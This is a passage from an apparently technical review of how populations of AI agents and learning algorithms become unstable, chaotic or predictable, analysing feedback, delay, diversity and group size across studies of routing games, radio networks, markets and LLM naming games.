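This ranking may not apply to real AI models because it depends on the sign of the coupling. Nagaraj describes the coupling as pulling each agent towards an average of the shared target and the other agents' weights, but in the equation the coupling is negative, so a rise in one agent's weights pushes the others down. If shared training data makes models more alike, the sign should be positive, and the ranking disappears. Nagaraj acknowledges that the simulations only check the algebra of a linear model and are not evidence about deployed systems.

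Even where agents move against one another, the advantage of the complete network depends on their adjusting gradually. If the 100 fully linked agents who want to differ act in rounds and remember only the last one (α = 1), they all abandon the more popular action at the same time, so the T they need rises from 0.25 to 24.75.

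## Overshooting when many agents react to the same resource or signal

The fully linked agents overshoot when they all abandon a popular action at once. This instability can arise without random payoffs or random interactions, because identical agents see the same error and correct it at the same time, so their corrections add up.

### One resource, N identical agents

Suppose N programs share a server. After each round, every program reads the excess load E, which is how far total demand is above the server's target, and cuts its own demand by kE. If demand is below the target, E is negative and the same rule makes the programs raise their demand. The next excess is

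E − N × kE = (1 − Nk)E

With k = 0.01 and a starting excess of 100, the next three values are:

- 50, 25 and 12.5 for 50 programs, because each round multiplies the excess by 0.5.
- 0, 0 and 0 for 100 programs, whose cuts add up to exactly the right amount.
- −50, 25 and −12.5 for 150 programs, which overshoot but settle.
- −150, 225 and −337.5 for 250 programs, whose swings keep growing.

Each program reacts mildly, cutting one unit for every 100 units the server is over, so k = 0.01. A single program would take about 69 rounds to halve the excess. With N programs, the excess is multiplied by 1 − Nk each round. It dies out only if 1 − Nk lies between −1 and 1, so the population has to stay below 200. With 250 programs, the combined response overshoots by more each round.

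In May's terms, this is the mean-driven instability that can occur when agents act in rounds and their average effect is negative. The example also assumes that all the agents react alike. Johnson varied this condition in experiments on scarce resources.

Old information lowers the limit. If the programs see the previous round's excess instead of the current one, the rule becomes

next E = current E − Nk × previous E

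When readings are one round old, the excess dies out only if Nk is below 1, so the limit falls from 200 programs to 100. The programs keep cutting after the excess has gone because their readings don't yet include the effect of their last cut. With 150 programs, the excess halves every round if readings are fresh, but the swings grow by about 22% per round if readings are one round old.

| Age of the reading, in rounds | Largest stable population at k = 0.01 |
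|---|---|
| 0 | 199 |
| 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 5 | 28 |
| 10 | 14 |

Gradual adjustment does not guarantee stability when the readings are old. If the programs adjust continuously based on the load τ units of time ago, the excess dies out only when Nkτ is below π/2, or about 1.57.

### From equilibrium to chaos on two roads

The server example is linear, so beyond the limit its swings grow forever. Swings are bounded in routing games, in which drivers choose between roads that get slower as they fill up. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analysed the simplest case, with two roads and a very large number of drivers.

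Let N be the total traffic and x the share of it on the first road. Each driver's travel time is αNx on the first road and βN(1 − x) on the second, where α + β = 1. In equilibrium the two times are equal, so x = β for any N. Let b denote this equilibrium share.

The drivers learn by multiplicative weights update, which is experience-weighted attraction without any forgetting. After each round, every driver multiplies the probability of each road by (1 − ε)^cost, then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The learning rate ε says how strongly drivers react. This gives

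next x = x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b)))

where a = N ln(1/(1 − ε)), or roughly Nε if ε is small. Traffic and learning rate therefore matter only through their combined effect on a.

At the equilibrium, the slope of this rule is 1 − ab(1 − b), which has the same form as 1 − Nk. The equilibrium becomes unstable once a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)). With ε = 0.01, the limit is about 800 units of traffic if b = 0.5 and about 950 if b = 0.7.

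What happens beyond the limit depends on whether the roads are equally good. If they are (b = 0.5), the limit is a = 8. Above it, almost every starting point leads to a cycle in which the crowd switches roads every round:

- At a = 10, the first road's share alternates between about 14% and 86%, and the average cost is 1.5 times the minimum.
- At a = 16, the share alternates between about 2% and 98%, and the cost is 1.9 times the minimum.

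As traffic on two equal roads grows further, travel time approaches twice the minimum, the same as if every driver took one road, but the drivers' choices never become chaotic.

With unequal roads (b = 0.7), Chotibut and colleagues' simulations go from a steady state to a cycle of two rounds, then four, and then to chaos as traffic increases. They prove that enough traffic produces a three-round cycle for any b other than 0.5. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, a rule of this kind that has a three-round cycle also has cycles of every other length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then move apart. For b = 0.7, the three-round cycle already exists at a = 18, less than twice the traffic at which the equilibrium loses stability.

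This property, Li–Yorke chaos, is weaker than the chaos that a positive Lyapunov exponent indicates in typical runs. The starting points that lead to chaos could be so rare that almost every other path ends in a simple cycle, so the proof alone does not show that drivers would normally experience chaos. The simulations are better evidence for that because they include a chaotic attractor, a set of states that draws in paths from ordinary starting points and keeps them moving irregularly.

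### Why an easy equilibrium does not help

The drivers' equilibrium is the solution of one linear equation, so the difficulty of the game doesn't explain the instability here, though it could in Galla and Farmer's random games. The equilibrium also minimises total cost, so the drivers' private interests don't conflict with their common interest.

The game also has no cycle of best responses like the one in Matching Pennies. Routing games have a potential function, a single quantity that falls whenever one small driver switches to a faster road. It is shaped like a bowl with the equilibrium at the bottom. One driver switching alone moves the traffic downhill, but when everyone switches at once, the traffic jumps across the bowl and can land higher on the other side.

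As in Matching Pennies, long-run averages don't show the instability. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the average share of traffic on each road converges exactly to its equilibrium value, even when the shares themselves cycle or vary chaotically.

Chotibut and colleagues extend the result to more than two roads, travel times that rise faster than traffic, drivers who differ, and finite numbers of drivers.

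Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) showed in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* that the instability does not depend on this one learning rule. Their learners choose the probabilities that minimise ε times the total past cost plus a penalty for extreme choices. Multiplicative weights update corresponds to one such penalty. Another standard penalty, the log barrier, raises the limit for two equal roads from a = 8 to a = 16. But for every penalty in the broad class they considered, enough traffic makes the equilibrium unstable and, if the roads are unequal, eventually causes chaos.

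Bielawski and colleagues also found a case where the Jacobian test misses chaos. With one specially chosen penalty and b = 0.61, the equilibrium is stable until a reaches about 3.28. At a = 3.25, drivers who start near the equilibrium return to it, but Li–Yorke chaos exists elsewhere. In simulations close to this value, some starting points lead to a chaotic attractor. They prove that this cannot happen with the most common penalties, because an equilibrium that withstands small disturbances then attracts every starting point where both roads are in use.

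### Smaller steps as the population grows

Agents can prevent overshooting by each reacting less as the population grows. If every program in the server example sets k = 0.5/N, the excess halves each round for any N.

The agents may not know N, though. If they set k = 0.5/M, where M is their estimate of N, the load becomes unstable once N exceeds four times M with fresh readings, or twice M with readings one round old.

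An agent could notice that the excess changes sign every round and conclude that the group is overreacting, but it can't do much about this alone. With 250 agents at k = 0.01, at least 51 would have to stop reacting altogether before the load settled.

Bielawski and colleagues doubt that self-interested agents would choose such small steps. They think finely tuned learning rates help keep the system stable, but selfish agents care more about short-term rewards and so adapt more aggressively. They cite experiments in which people's learning rates were much larger than the theoretically safe rates. Those experiments are evidence about people, however, and a developer who controls a whole population of AI agents could set their learning rate. Their argument seems more relevant to agents with competing owners.

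Learning theorists often let the step shrink over time instead, for example as 1/√t in round t. This eventually works if the population is fixed, but for two equal roads with 1,000 units of traffic, the equilibrium becomes stable only after about 15,600 rounds, or 43 years of daily commuting. With 10,000 units, it takes about 1.6 million rounds. Chotibut and colleagues also show that if traffic grows in proportion to √t from a high enough starting level, the system can stay chaotic forever.

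They also cite simulations of 20 devices choosing among three wireless networks, in which multiplicative weights update failed to settle and did worse than a simple greedy rule. In later work on a related algorithm, the group that ran the simulations blamed slow stabilisation, so the failure may not have been overshooting.

More agents cause overshooting only if the resource does not grow with them. If both roads are widened in proportion to traffic, α and β shrink as 1/N, and a stays constant. This resembles the dilution that removes May's limit on size. Rescaling the delays on paper so that the worst possible jam always counts as 1 changes nothing, because the real delay still grows with N.

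### Delayed punishment

Delay can destabilise a population of any size. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models agents who gain from breaking the rules. An institution punishes them more often when violations are common, but it acts on information that is Δ units of time old.

Without delay, the share of rule-breakers settles where the expected punishment cancels the gain. Near that point, a small deviation u follows

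u'(t) = −b u(t − Δ)

Here b measures how strongly punishment pushes the share back. The equilibrium is stable if bΔ is below π/2, the same condition as for the delayed server but with b in place of Nk. Itkin proves that the share starts to oscillate once bΔ passes this threshold, with swings that grow smoothly from zero as the delay increases. A sharper response by the institution raises b, so the equilibrium becomes unstable at a shorter delay.

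This condition does not depend on the number of agents, because the institution reacts to the share of rule-breakers rather than their number. Delay would therefore be as dangerous in a small population as in a large one.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network with six communities, comparing three types of agent over 50 runs each. Fixed-policy agents ignored the institution. Reactive agents had no memory and applied a threshold rule to the latest alarm level. Q-learners learned to estimate the reward from each action. A run counted as a "runaway" if the share of the most radical agents exceeded 40% at any time in its second half.

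| Delay in steps | Fixed policy | Reactive | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The reactive agents give the clearest evidence that delay causes the instability, since all their runs were stable without it. The change was abrupt, with 90% of runs stable at a delay of two steps but 62% running away at three. Delay didn't destabilise the fixed-policy agents because they never responded to the punishment and so formed no feedback loop.

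Itkin concludes that learning reduces the effect of delay, because Q-learners remember past punishment and don't exploit every quiet period. The results support this, but the Q-learners were less stable to begin with, and fewer than half of their runs were stable even with no delay. The percentages also depend on the 40% cut-off. With a 50% cut-off, the runaway rate of reactive agents at a delay of 20 falls from 96% to 64%, although the order of the three agent types stays the same.

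### Two agents in a radio network

Two agents can be enough to cause overshooting. A pair of bidding programs with opposed reactions doubled a disturbance every round. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) looked for the same effect in a 5G mobile network by running two agents on working network software with simulated radio signals. Both agents were simple rule-based programs that stood in for more sophisticated AI agents.

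One agent protected a group of users from slow connections. When their delay exceeded 18 milliseconds, it raised their quota of radio capacity by two blocks, out of 51. The other agent saved energy. When less than 72% of the available capacity was in use, it lowered the cap on total capacity by two blocks.

Each agent's actions can prompt the other to act. A larger quota makes more capacity look idle, so the energy agent lowers the cap. The lower cap slows the connections, so the first agent asks for a larger quota. Both agents acted every five seconds, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang estimate that an agent had to wait about seven seconds to see the effect of an action.

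The cap moved by an average of 8.4 blocks after an initial settling period when both agents were running, but did not move when only the first agent was. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang take this as proof that the interaction caused the swings, but only the energy agent could change the cap, and they report no runs with that agent alone. The energy agent might have moved the cap simply because traffic rose and fell during the test.

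Their evidence for a lasting oscillation is also weak. They argue mathematically that a sustained cycle should move the cap by at least four blocks with these settings. During the second wave of traffic, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs, so only one run reached the four-block minimum.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang then added an arbiter, a program that checked every proposed change and enforced a wait of at least eight seconds between changes to the same setting. Movement of the cap fell from 8.4 blocks to 0.4. The wait fits the theory that old readings cause the overshoot, but it accounted for only 2% of the rejected proposals. The arbiter rejected the other 98% because the quotas would no longer have fitted under the cap. The experiment shows that two agents can interfere with each other on real network software. Testing whether delay was responsible would require varying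 the delay, which they leave to future work.

### When agents follow one another

Agents who share a resource push back against an excess. Agents who share a signal may reinforce it instead, for example by selling because others are selling. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model this for a fleet of financial AI agents. The harm that agent i causes is

harmᵢ = common shock + λ × (average harm of the others) + own shock

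The responsiveness λ, between 0 and 1, says how much of the others' average an agent passes on. Averaging the equation over all the agents and solving it gives

average harm = (common shock + average own shock) / (1 − λ)

The factor 1/(1 − λ) is a feedback multiplier. A shock of size 1 makes the agents add λ, they respond to that by adding λ², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − λ). Interaction doubles the harm at λ = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at λ = 0.9.

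As long as λ is below 1, each reaction is smaller than the one before and the total is finite, so the reactions amplify the harm without making the system unstable. As in the arms-race model, fleet size matters only if each agent's total responsiveness grows with it. For example, if each agent added 0.01 times the harm of every other agent, the multiplier would be 2 for 51 agents and would grow without limit as the fleet approached 101.

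According to Nagaraj and Lee, interaction alone raises average harm in a large fleet but leaves it predictable, because without a common shock the agents' own shocks average out before the multiplier acts on them. The exception is a fleet whose responsiveness rises under stress. If λ goes from 0.5 in calm conditions to 0.8 in a crisis, the multiplier rises from 2 to 5 for every agent at once, so average harm becomes unpredictable even though the agents share no other shock.

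These theorems are about an assumed equation, and the paper's numbers are illustrative. Nobody has yet estimated λ for deployed agents, and Nagaraj and Lee call calibration the central open problem.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-known case of automated agents reacting to one signal is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points in less than half an hour, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010). The US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

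Investigators traced the flash crash of May 6, 2010 to one large sale at a time when traders were already nervous. An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed for a fixed 9% share of trading (Varma, 2010, *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*). The investigators' summary, reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), warns that such a program can cause extreme price movements, especially if it ignores prices. It adds that interaction between automated selling programs and trading algorithms can quickly leave a market without willing buyers, and that heavy trading doesn't prove that there are buyers.

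A program that targets a share of trading volume can speed up its own selling. Suppose each contract it sells leads other traders to trade m more contracts among themselves. Volume rises, so the program sells more to keep its 9% share. This gives the multiplier 1/(1 − λ) again, with λ = 0.09(1 + m). At m = 5, the program sells about twice as fast as at m = 0, and just above m = 10 the speed has no limit. These values of m are only illustrative, but they show how other traders' responses can make a program with a seemingly cautious rule sell very fast.

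High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were suspected early on of causing the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later examined every transaction in the futures contract on that day and the three days before. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This is evidence against the idea that a sudden change in their behavior started the crash.

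These traders could still have contributed to the crash while following the same rule throughout, just as the 250 programs on the overloaded server never change their rule and still drive the load further from its target. The finding fits the view, reported by Hammond and colleagues, that trading algorithms contributed to the crash without causing it. It does not support the idea that agents become more responsive under stress, at least for these traders.

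Not everyone accepted the official explanation. Varma complained that the report offered few convincing answers after five months of work. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". In Chilton's account, traders were nervous about bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were already scarce when the large sale began. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then spread the disruption to other markets within minutes.

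The crash is therefore a better example of feedback among automated agents than of what happens as their number grows. The official finding does not depend on how many algorithms were trading. The initial push came from a single program that was large enough to move the market and followed a rule that ignored prices.

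## Whether diversity among agents stabilises or destabilises

The programs on the overloaded server overshot because they all made the same correction at the same time. A more varied population might seem safer, but that depends on what varies. "Diversity" can mean at least three things:

- **Different underlying models.** None of the theories so far varies this, because their agents are equations with no language model behind them.
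- **Different reactions to the same situation.** May's theory varies this through the spread σ, which is zero in the server example.
- **A larger menu of actions.** The theory of learning in games varies this. In the two-player simulations of Sanders and colleagues, play became less stable as the number of actions grew, up to about 50.

The effect of giving players more actions, like that of adding players, depends on whether payoffs are rescaled. Without rescaling, the exploration rate that two players need for stability falls from about 0.52 with ten actions to 0.23 with fifty.

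Agents running on the same model can also react differently. Qi and Guan (2026) simulated 22 cars on a 230-metre ring road in *Sustained Heterogeneity*. Copies of one language model, all with the same prompt, adjusted each car's speed every half second. The copies kept choosing different adjustments, and stop-and-go waves formed. Rule-based cars produced no such waves, even when each had its own following distance and reaction settings.

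Qi and Guan conclude that the persistent differences cause the waves. But each car also had a different gap and speed, and an unstable driving rule would turn small differences in situation into large ones in behaviour. The persistent differences changed by only about 8% when they varied how randomly the model chose its words, which seems to fit this explanation at least as well as theirs.

### Too similar or too varied

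Suppose 400 agents all respond to one another, adjust gradually and have damping of 1. May's condition then gives three cases:

- Every effect is 0.005. The pushes on each agent add up to 399 × 0.005, or about 2, which is twice the damping. The population is unstable.
- The effects average zero, with a spread of 0.04. The radius of May's disk is 0.04 × √400 = 0.8, which is less than the damping. The population is stable.
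- The effects average zero, with a spread of 0.06. The radius is 1.2, and the population is unstable again.

The unstable population's effects are typically about one-eighth as large as the stable population's, but it is unstable because they all act in the same direction instead of mostly cancelling. When the effects vary, the population stays stable up to a spread of 0.05.

In May's model, responses vary from pair to pair, so an agent may follow one partner and move against another. Agents can also differ more simply, with each treating all the others alike. Suppose that m of the 400 agents move against everyone by 0.005 and the rest follow everyone by 0.005. The leading eigenvalue then depends on the sum of the agents' responses, which is about 2 − 0.01m, so the population becomes stable once about 100 agents are contrarian. These differences do not create a disk of eigenvalues that could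 later destabilise the population.

On the server, too, varying how strongly the programs react makes no difference if the total stays the same. If half of the 250 programs react with k = 0.005 and the other half with k = 0.015, the load is exactly as unstable as when they all use 0.01. Varying the timing would help. If half the programs reacted in one round and the other half in the next, each round would multiply the excess load by −0.25 instead of −1.5, and the excess would quickly die out.

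### Johnson's experiment on a scarce resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied how agents built on different language models share a limited resource. In the main experiment, seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that overloaded whenever more than C of them tried to use it, where C ranged from 1 to 6. The agents ran on small models from three families (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT), with 124 to 410 million parameters.

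Each round had four steps:

1. The agent's model read how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds, and gave a probability for each possible number in the next round.
2. Separate code added up the probabilities for 0 to C. The total was the model's forecast that there would be room.
3. The agent's disposition, p, determined what it did with the forecast. At p = 1 it tried to use the resource with the forecast probability, and at p = 0 with one minus that probability.
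4. Agents gained a point for trying when there was room or holding back when there was not, and otherwise lost a point.

Johnson switched on three features in turn: different models, learning (agents adjust p in small random steps) and groups (agents join others with a similar p and are influenced by them). The runs with different models lasted 500 rounds, and Johnson repeated each one 20 times.

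| Level | Models | Learning | Groups | Overload at C = 1 to 3 | Overload at C = 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No | Lowest, 26–35% | 34–36% |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No | Highest | Above levels 4 and 5 |
| 3 | Different | No | No | Between levels 1 and 5 | Between levels 1 and 5 |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No | Above level 5 | Near zero |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes | 91.5% at C = 1 | Near zero, but generally above level 4 |

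The percentages for level 1 follow from its definition, in which each agent independently tries with probability C/7. The ranking reverses when there is room for about half the population. Johnson found the same reversal with 11 and 15 agents.

Johnson attributes the reversal to group size. At level 5, the agents typically split into three that follow their forecasts, three that go against them, and one loner. A single group of three overloads the resource when C = 2, but one group and the loner fit within its capacity when C = 4.

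A simpler explanation may be that the reversal comes mostly from demand staying near half the population, whatever the capacity. The number of agents who try to use the resource stays around three or four even when there is room for more, partly because followers and opponents offset one another. Seven agents who each flipped a fair coin would overload the resource in 94% of rounds at C = 1, 50% at C = 3 and 6% at C = 5. The 94% is close to the 91.5% at level 5, and the coin-flip curve crosses the level 1 curve in the same place as the level 5 curve does.

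This would also explain why groups help only when the resource is scarce. With 15 agents, groups lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points at C = 6 and raised it by 8.9 points at C = 10. Agents that act in blocs make demand vary more around its average. When average demand is above capacity, this variation brings demand within capacity in more rounds, and when average demand is below capacity, it causes more overloads.

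Johnson concludes that model diversity increases overload when resources are scarce. That conclusion depends on comparing the diverse agents with level 1, where agents act on coin flips whose odds are set in advance to match the capacity. Between the two levels that have learning but no groups, agents with different models did better than agents with identical ones, both when the resource was scarce and when it was plentiful. This comparison is also imperfect, because Johnson calculated the result for identical models with a formula but got the result for different models by running them.

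The overload looks like a poor steady outcome rather than instability. The groups form within about 50 rounds, and the split into three, three and one is then fairly stable. Demand keeps fluctuating, but it would do so even in a perfectly stable population because each decision is a weighted coin flip. Johnson did not test whether small disturbances grow.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with larger commercial models. With four agents and room for two, the resource overloaded in 72.5% of rounds with the more capable models and 53.8% with the less capable ones. It would overload in 31.25% of rounds if each agent flipped a coin. The runs also differed in the agents' personality prompts and in how their choices were randomised, so capability may not explain the difference between the models.

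Mori and Johnson also gave all the agents in a group the same personality. With three agents and room for one, the overload rate was 25% for cautious agents, 70% for contrarians, 81% for trend-followers and 89% for optimists. If each agent had instead tried for the place at random with a probability of one third, the rate would have been 25.9%. Cautious agents did about as well as that, so a shared personality was not harmful in itself.

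### The case for diversity: shared models fail together

If many agents use the same model, they are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal version of this argument to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when everyone adopts it. Noisier evaluators can do better collectively if their errors are independent.

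How much diversity helps depends on how correlated the errors are. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, consider N agents whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents reduces the variance in their average behaviour that comes from independent differences between them, but not the variance they share. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and measured the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and true value did not explain. The shared variance in this part was about half of a single model's variance, so averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of that variance.

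The correlation was higher between more capable models, but having the same developer made no clear difference. Both results are uncertain because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so overlap heavily. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, provide broader evidence from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across developers. Unlike Ross and colleagues, they also found more agreement between models from the same developer, on both leaderboards they studied.

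The 33% baseline assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on how we think independent models would behave, and on which models and questions we compare. Some of the agreement may come from the questions rather than from flaws the models share.

Similar agents are not always harmful, either. Ross and colleagues also simulated markets in which language-model traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, adding more of them brought prices closer to the asset's true value. But when every model read false comments claiming that the official estimate of value was 25–30% too high, a market of only language models mispriced the asset five to seven times as much as the random traders. Each market used copies of a single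 model, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture of models would have mispriced the asset less.

Agents that react to prices in the same way can also form a feedback loop. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, added 400 agents to a simulated market, all based on a model that sells when prices fall. The market crashed by 17.3%, compared with 9.2% without the added agents.

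*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) separates the effects of model diversity and reaction diversity in a simulation of AI advisers that manage clients' investments. Each adviser gets its opinions about shares from one of several model providers, and many also follow rules that make them sell automatically when volatility or losses rise. Spreading clients over more providers raised the measure of extreme market-wide selling by only 0.2%. The measure fell by 63% when the 
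advisers were given different rule settings, their trades were spread over several days and a circuit breaker was added.

According to Kohli, this is because the models' opinions mostly move money from one share to another, whereas the automatic rules sell everything at once. Having more providers did limit the damage when one of them failed. False information pushed the market down by 1.05% when it reached a provider with 80% of the clients, but by only 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers. The advisers are equations rather than language models. With the calibrated settings, their selling also amplified market falls without causing a runaway decline, so these results concern the size of shocks more than stability.

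### The case against: mixed populations are harder to predict

A developer can test a population of identical agents before deploying it, but may not know which other models those agents will interact with. Results from one model may not carry over to another. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that populations built on different model families cooperated in markedly different ways.

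Tests with a single model can also miss effects that appear only in mixtures. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated social networks with 20 to 40 agents and two to four models. They measured how many comments each agent's posts received. The agent's model explained 10.2% of the variation with two models in the network, 15.6% with three and 31.7% with four. Its persona (the character assigned in its prompt) explained less as models were added.

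This increase may partly reflect which models took part. One model consistently attracted comments and another consistently deterred agents. All the four-model networks contained both, but only one of the ten possible pairs of models does. The number of agents also rose with the number of models.

Predictions can fail even when agents differ only in their position in the network. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated 1,000 copies of one model, each deciding whether to share a post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared. When 20 of its 100 contacts had shared the post, the probability of sharing was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post.

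Baumann and Starnini then tried to predict how far posts would spread by assuming that every agent responded in the same average way when a given fraction of its contacts shared a post. On networks with a few very well-connected agents, the predicted spread was wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points of the population on average. The error disappeared on networks where every agent had the same number of contacts. It also mostly disappeared on the original networks when they used the response they had measured for each number of contacts. So the average was misleading because agents reacted differently, but the population's behaviour was still predictable once that variation had been measured.

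Differences in persona don't necessarily prevent prediction either. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng et al., 2026) fitted a model of social pressure to groups of agents that exchange messages and revise their opinions. Most groups had 32 agents, each with its own persona. Given only the agents' initial opinions, the fitted model predicted how individual opinions would change on new questions, and it outperformed standard baselines. Each group in the main experiments ran on a single language model, so these experiments don't show whether groups that mix language models would be as predictable.

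Agents that all run on the same model can still behave unpredictably as a group. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had populations of 720 agents recommend songs from a list of 48. Each population ran on one of 13 models, and its agents had varied backgrounds and musical tastes. When agents could see earlier recommendations, parallel populations running on the same model ended up with different favourites, and early choices strongly influenced which songs won. This looks more like a system with several possible steady outcomes than like chaos. The experiment included no populations of identical agents, so it does not show whether they would have herded more.

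## Language-model populations that become more predictable as they grow

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (final version August 2026) reports that the kind of luck that decided the song recommenders' favourites can matter less as a population grows. In most of its simulations, luck stopped mattering at all once the population was large enough. This is the strongest evidence so far against a simple rule that more agents mean more chaos.

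### The naming game at different sizes

In each interaction of this naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, such as "her" and "his". Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and nothing rewards the population as a whole for agreeing. Quadir, a communications officer at the lead author's university, adds that the agents never learn that they belong to a group.

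Querying a language model for every choice would make large populations far too expensive to simulate. But a memory of up to five interactions can have only 1,365 different contents, so the experimenters queried each model on all of them in advance and stored the probability of each word in a table. The simulated agents drew their words from this table, and their behaviour closely matched that of agents that queried the model directly.

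The simulations covered four models (Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B) and eleven word pairs, typically with 1,000 runs per setting. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the experimenters counted how often populations that reached consensus settled on "African":

| Agents | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

For every combination of model and word pair, there was a population size above which all the runs that reached consensus chose the same word. This threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

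Size can have this effect because chance is less likely to outweigh a slight shared preference in a larger group. In a simpler example, suppose each agent independently picks word A with probability 55%, and the early majority wins. Word A then wins 57% of the time with three agents, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001.

In the naming game, however, a population's preference can come from the interaction between agents. Single agents had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his" whichever model they ran on, but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", yet groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A developer who tested five of these agents would be misled about how a thousand behave, even though the larger population is more predictable.

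### The equation for a very large population

To explain the certainty of large populations, the experimenters derived a mean-field equation. Let xₖ be the fraction of agents whose memory has content k. Then

xₖ' = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

The first term covers agents who leave state k because an interaction changes their memory. The second covers agents who enter state k. An agent with memory i meets one with memory j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and ends up with memory k with probability Pₖ(i, j). Since the number of agents does not appear in the equation and every population starts with empty memories, all very large populations with the same table follow the same path.

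The Jacobian test checks whether a consensus survives a few stray words. In the simplest case, agents remember only one interaction. Suppose everyone says A, and an agent that remembers only A always repeats it. If one agent now says B, the speaker and the hearer both remember B. Let s be the probability that the speaker says B next time, and h the probability that the hearer does. One stray B then leads to s + h new ones on average, and the eigenvalue that determines stability is s + h − 1.

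- With s = 0.5 and h = 0.3, it is −0.2. The stray word dies out, and the consensus on A is stable.
- With s = 0.7 and h = 0.6, it is 0.3. The stray word spreads.

In this one-round version, the eigenvalue for a consensus on B is 1 − s − h, so one consensus is stable exactly when the other is unstable. With longer memories, both are stable if agents ignore a single odd word among five rounds of agreement, and both are unstable if agents overreact to such a word in either consensus.

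For most models and word pairs, the full Jacobian showed that consensus was stable either on only the more successful word or on both words. Where both are stable, large populations still choose the same word every time because they start from the same state. A population that starts with different memories could therefore end up with the other word.

Two word pairs were exceptions, as large Llama populations often failed to agree on "less" or "more" and on "old" or "young". Both consensus states are unstable for the first pair, while the second pair has one unstable state and one borderline state with an eigenvalue close to zero. In both the mean-field equation and the simulations, the populations ended up with a mixture of words that kept changing.

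In these cases, growth made consensus less likely. A small population can reach unanimity by chance and stay there, because agents that remember only one word repeat it. This is extremely unlikely in a large population, so the underlying instability becomes visible. The changing mixture may be a cycle, but the experimenters left systematic analysis to later work.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

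A large population averages out the random part of its members' choices. If each of N agents chooses between two options by flipping a coin, the share that chooses the first option typically varies by 0.5/√N. That is 5 percentage points for 100 agents and half a point for 10,000.

This only works if the random parts are independent. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, measured how the model DeepSeek responds to economic news and simulated populations of agents that misread the news slightly. For decisions about how much to consume, errors that differed from agent to agent averaged out as the population grew. When whole communities shared an error, adding communities helped, but adding agents to existing ones did not. For decisions about whether to work, even errors that differed from agent to agent left a bias that did not shrink, because the response was strongly curved and so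 the average response to many different readings differed from the response to the average reading.

Averaging also leaves the rule for the population's average behaviour unchanged. Suppose that each round, noise shifts the average by at most ε and the rule multiplies any existing deviation from the predicted path by at most L. Itkin shows that if L is below 1, the deviation never exceeds ε/(1 − L), so a large population stays close to that path. If L is above 1, the deviation may grow exponentially.

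Adding agents does little to make a population more predictable if its average behaviour follows the chaotic logistic map, where differences double each round on average. With 10,000 agents, noise of half a percentage point would swamp a prediction after about seven rounds. With a million agents, a hundred times as many, it would take about ten.

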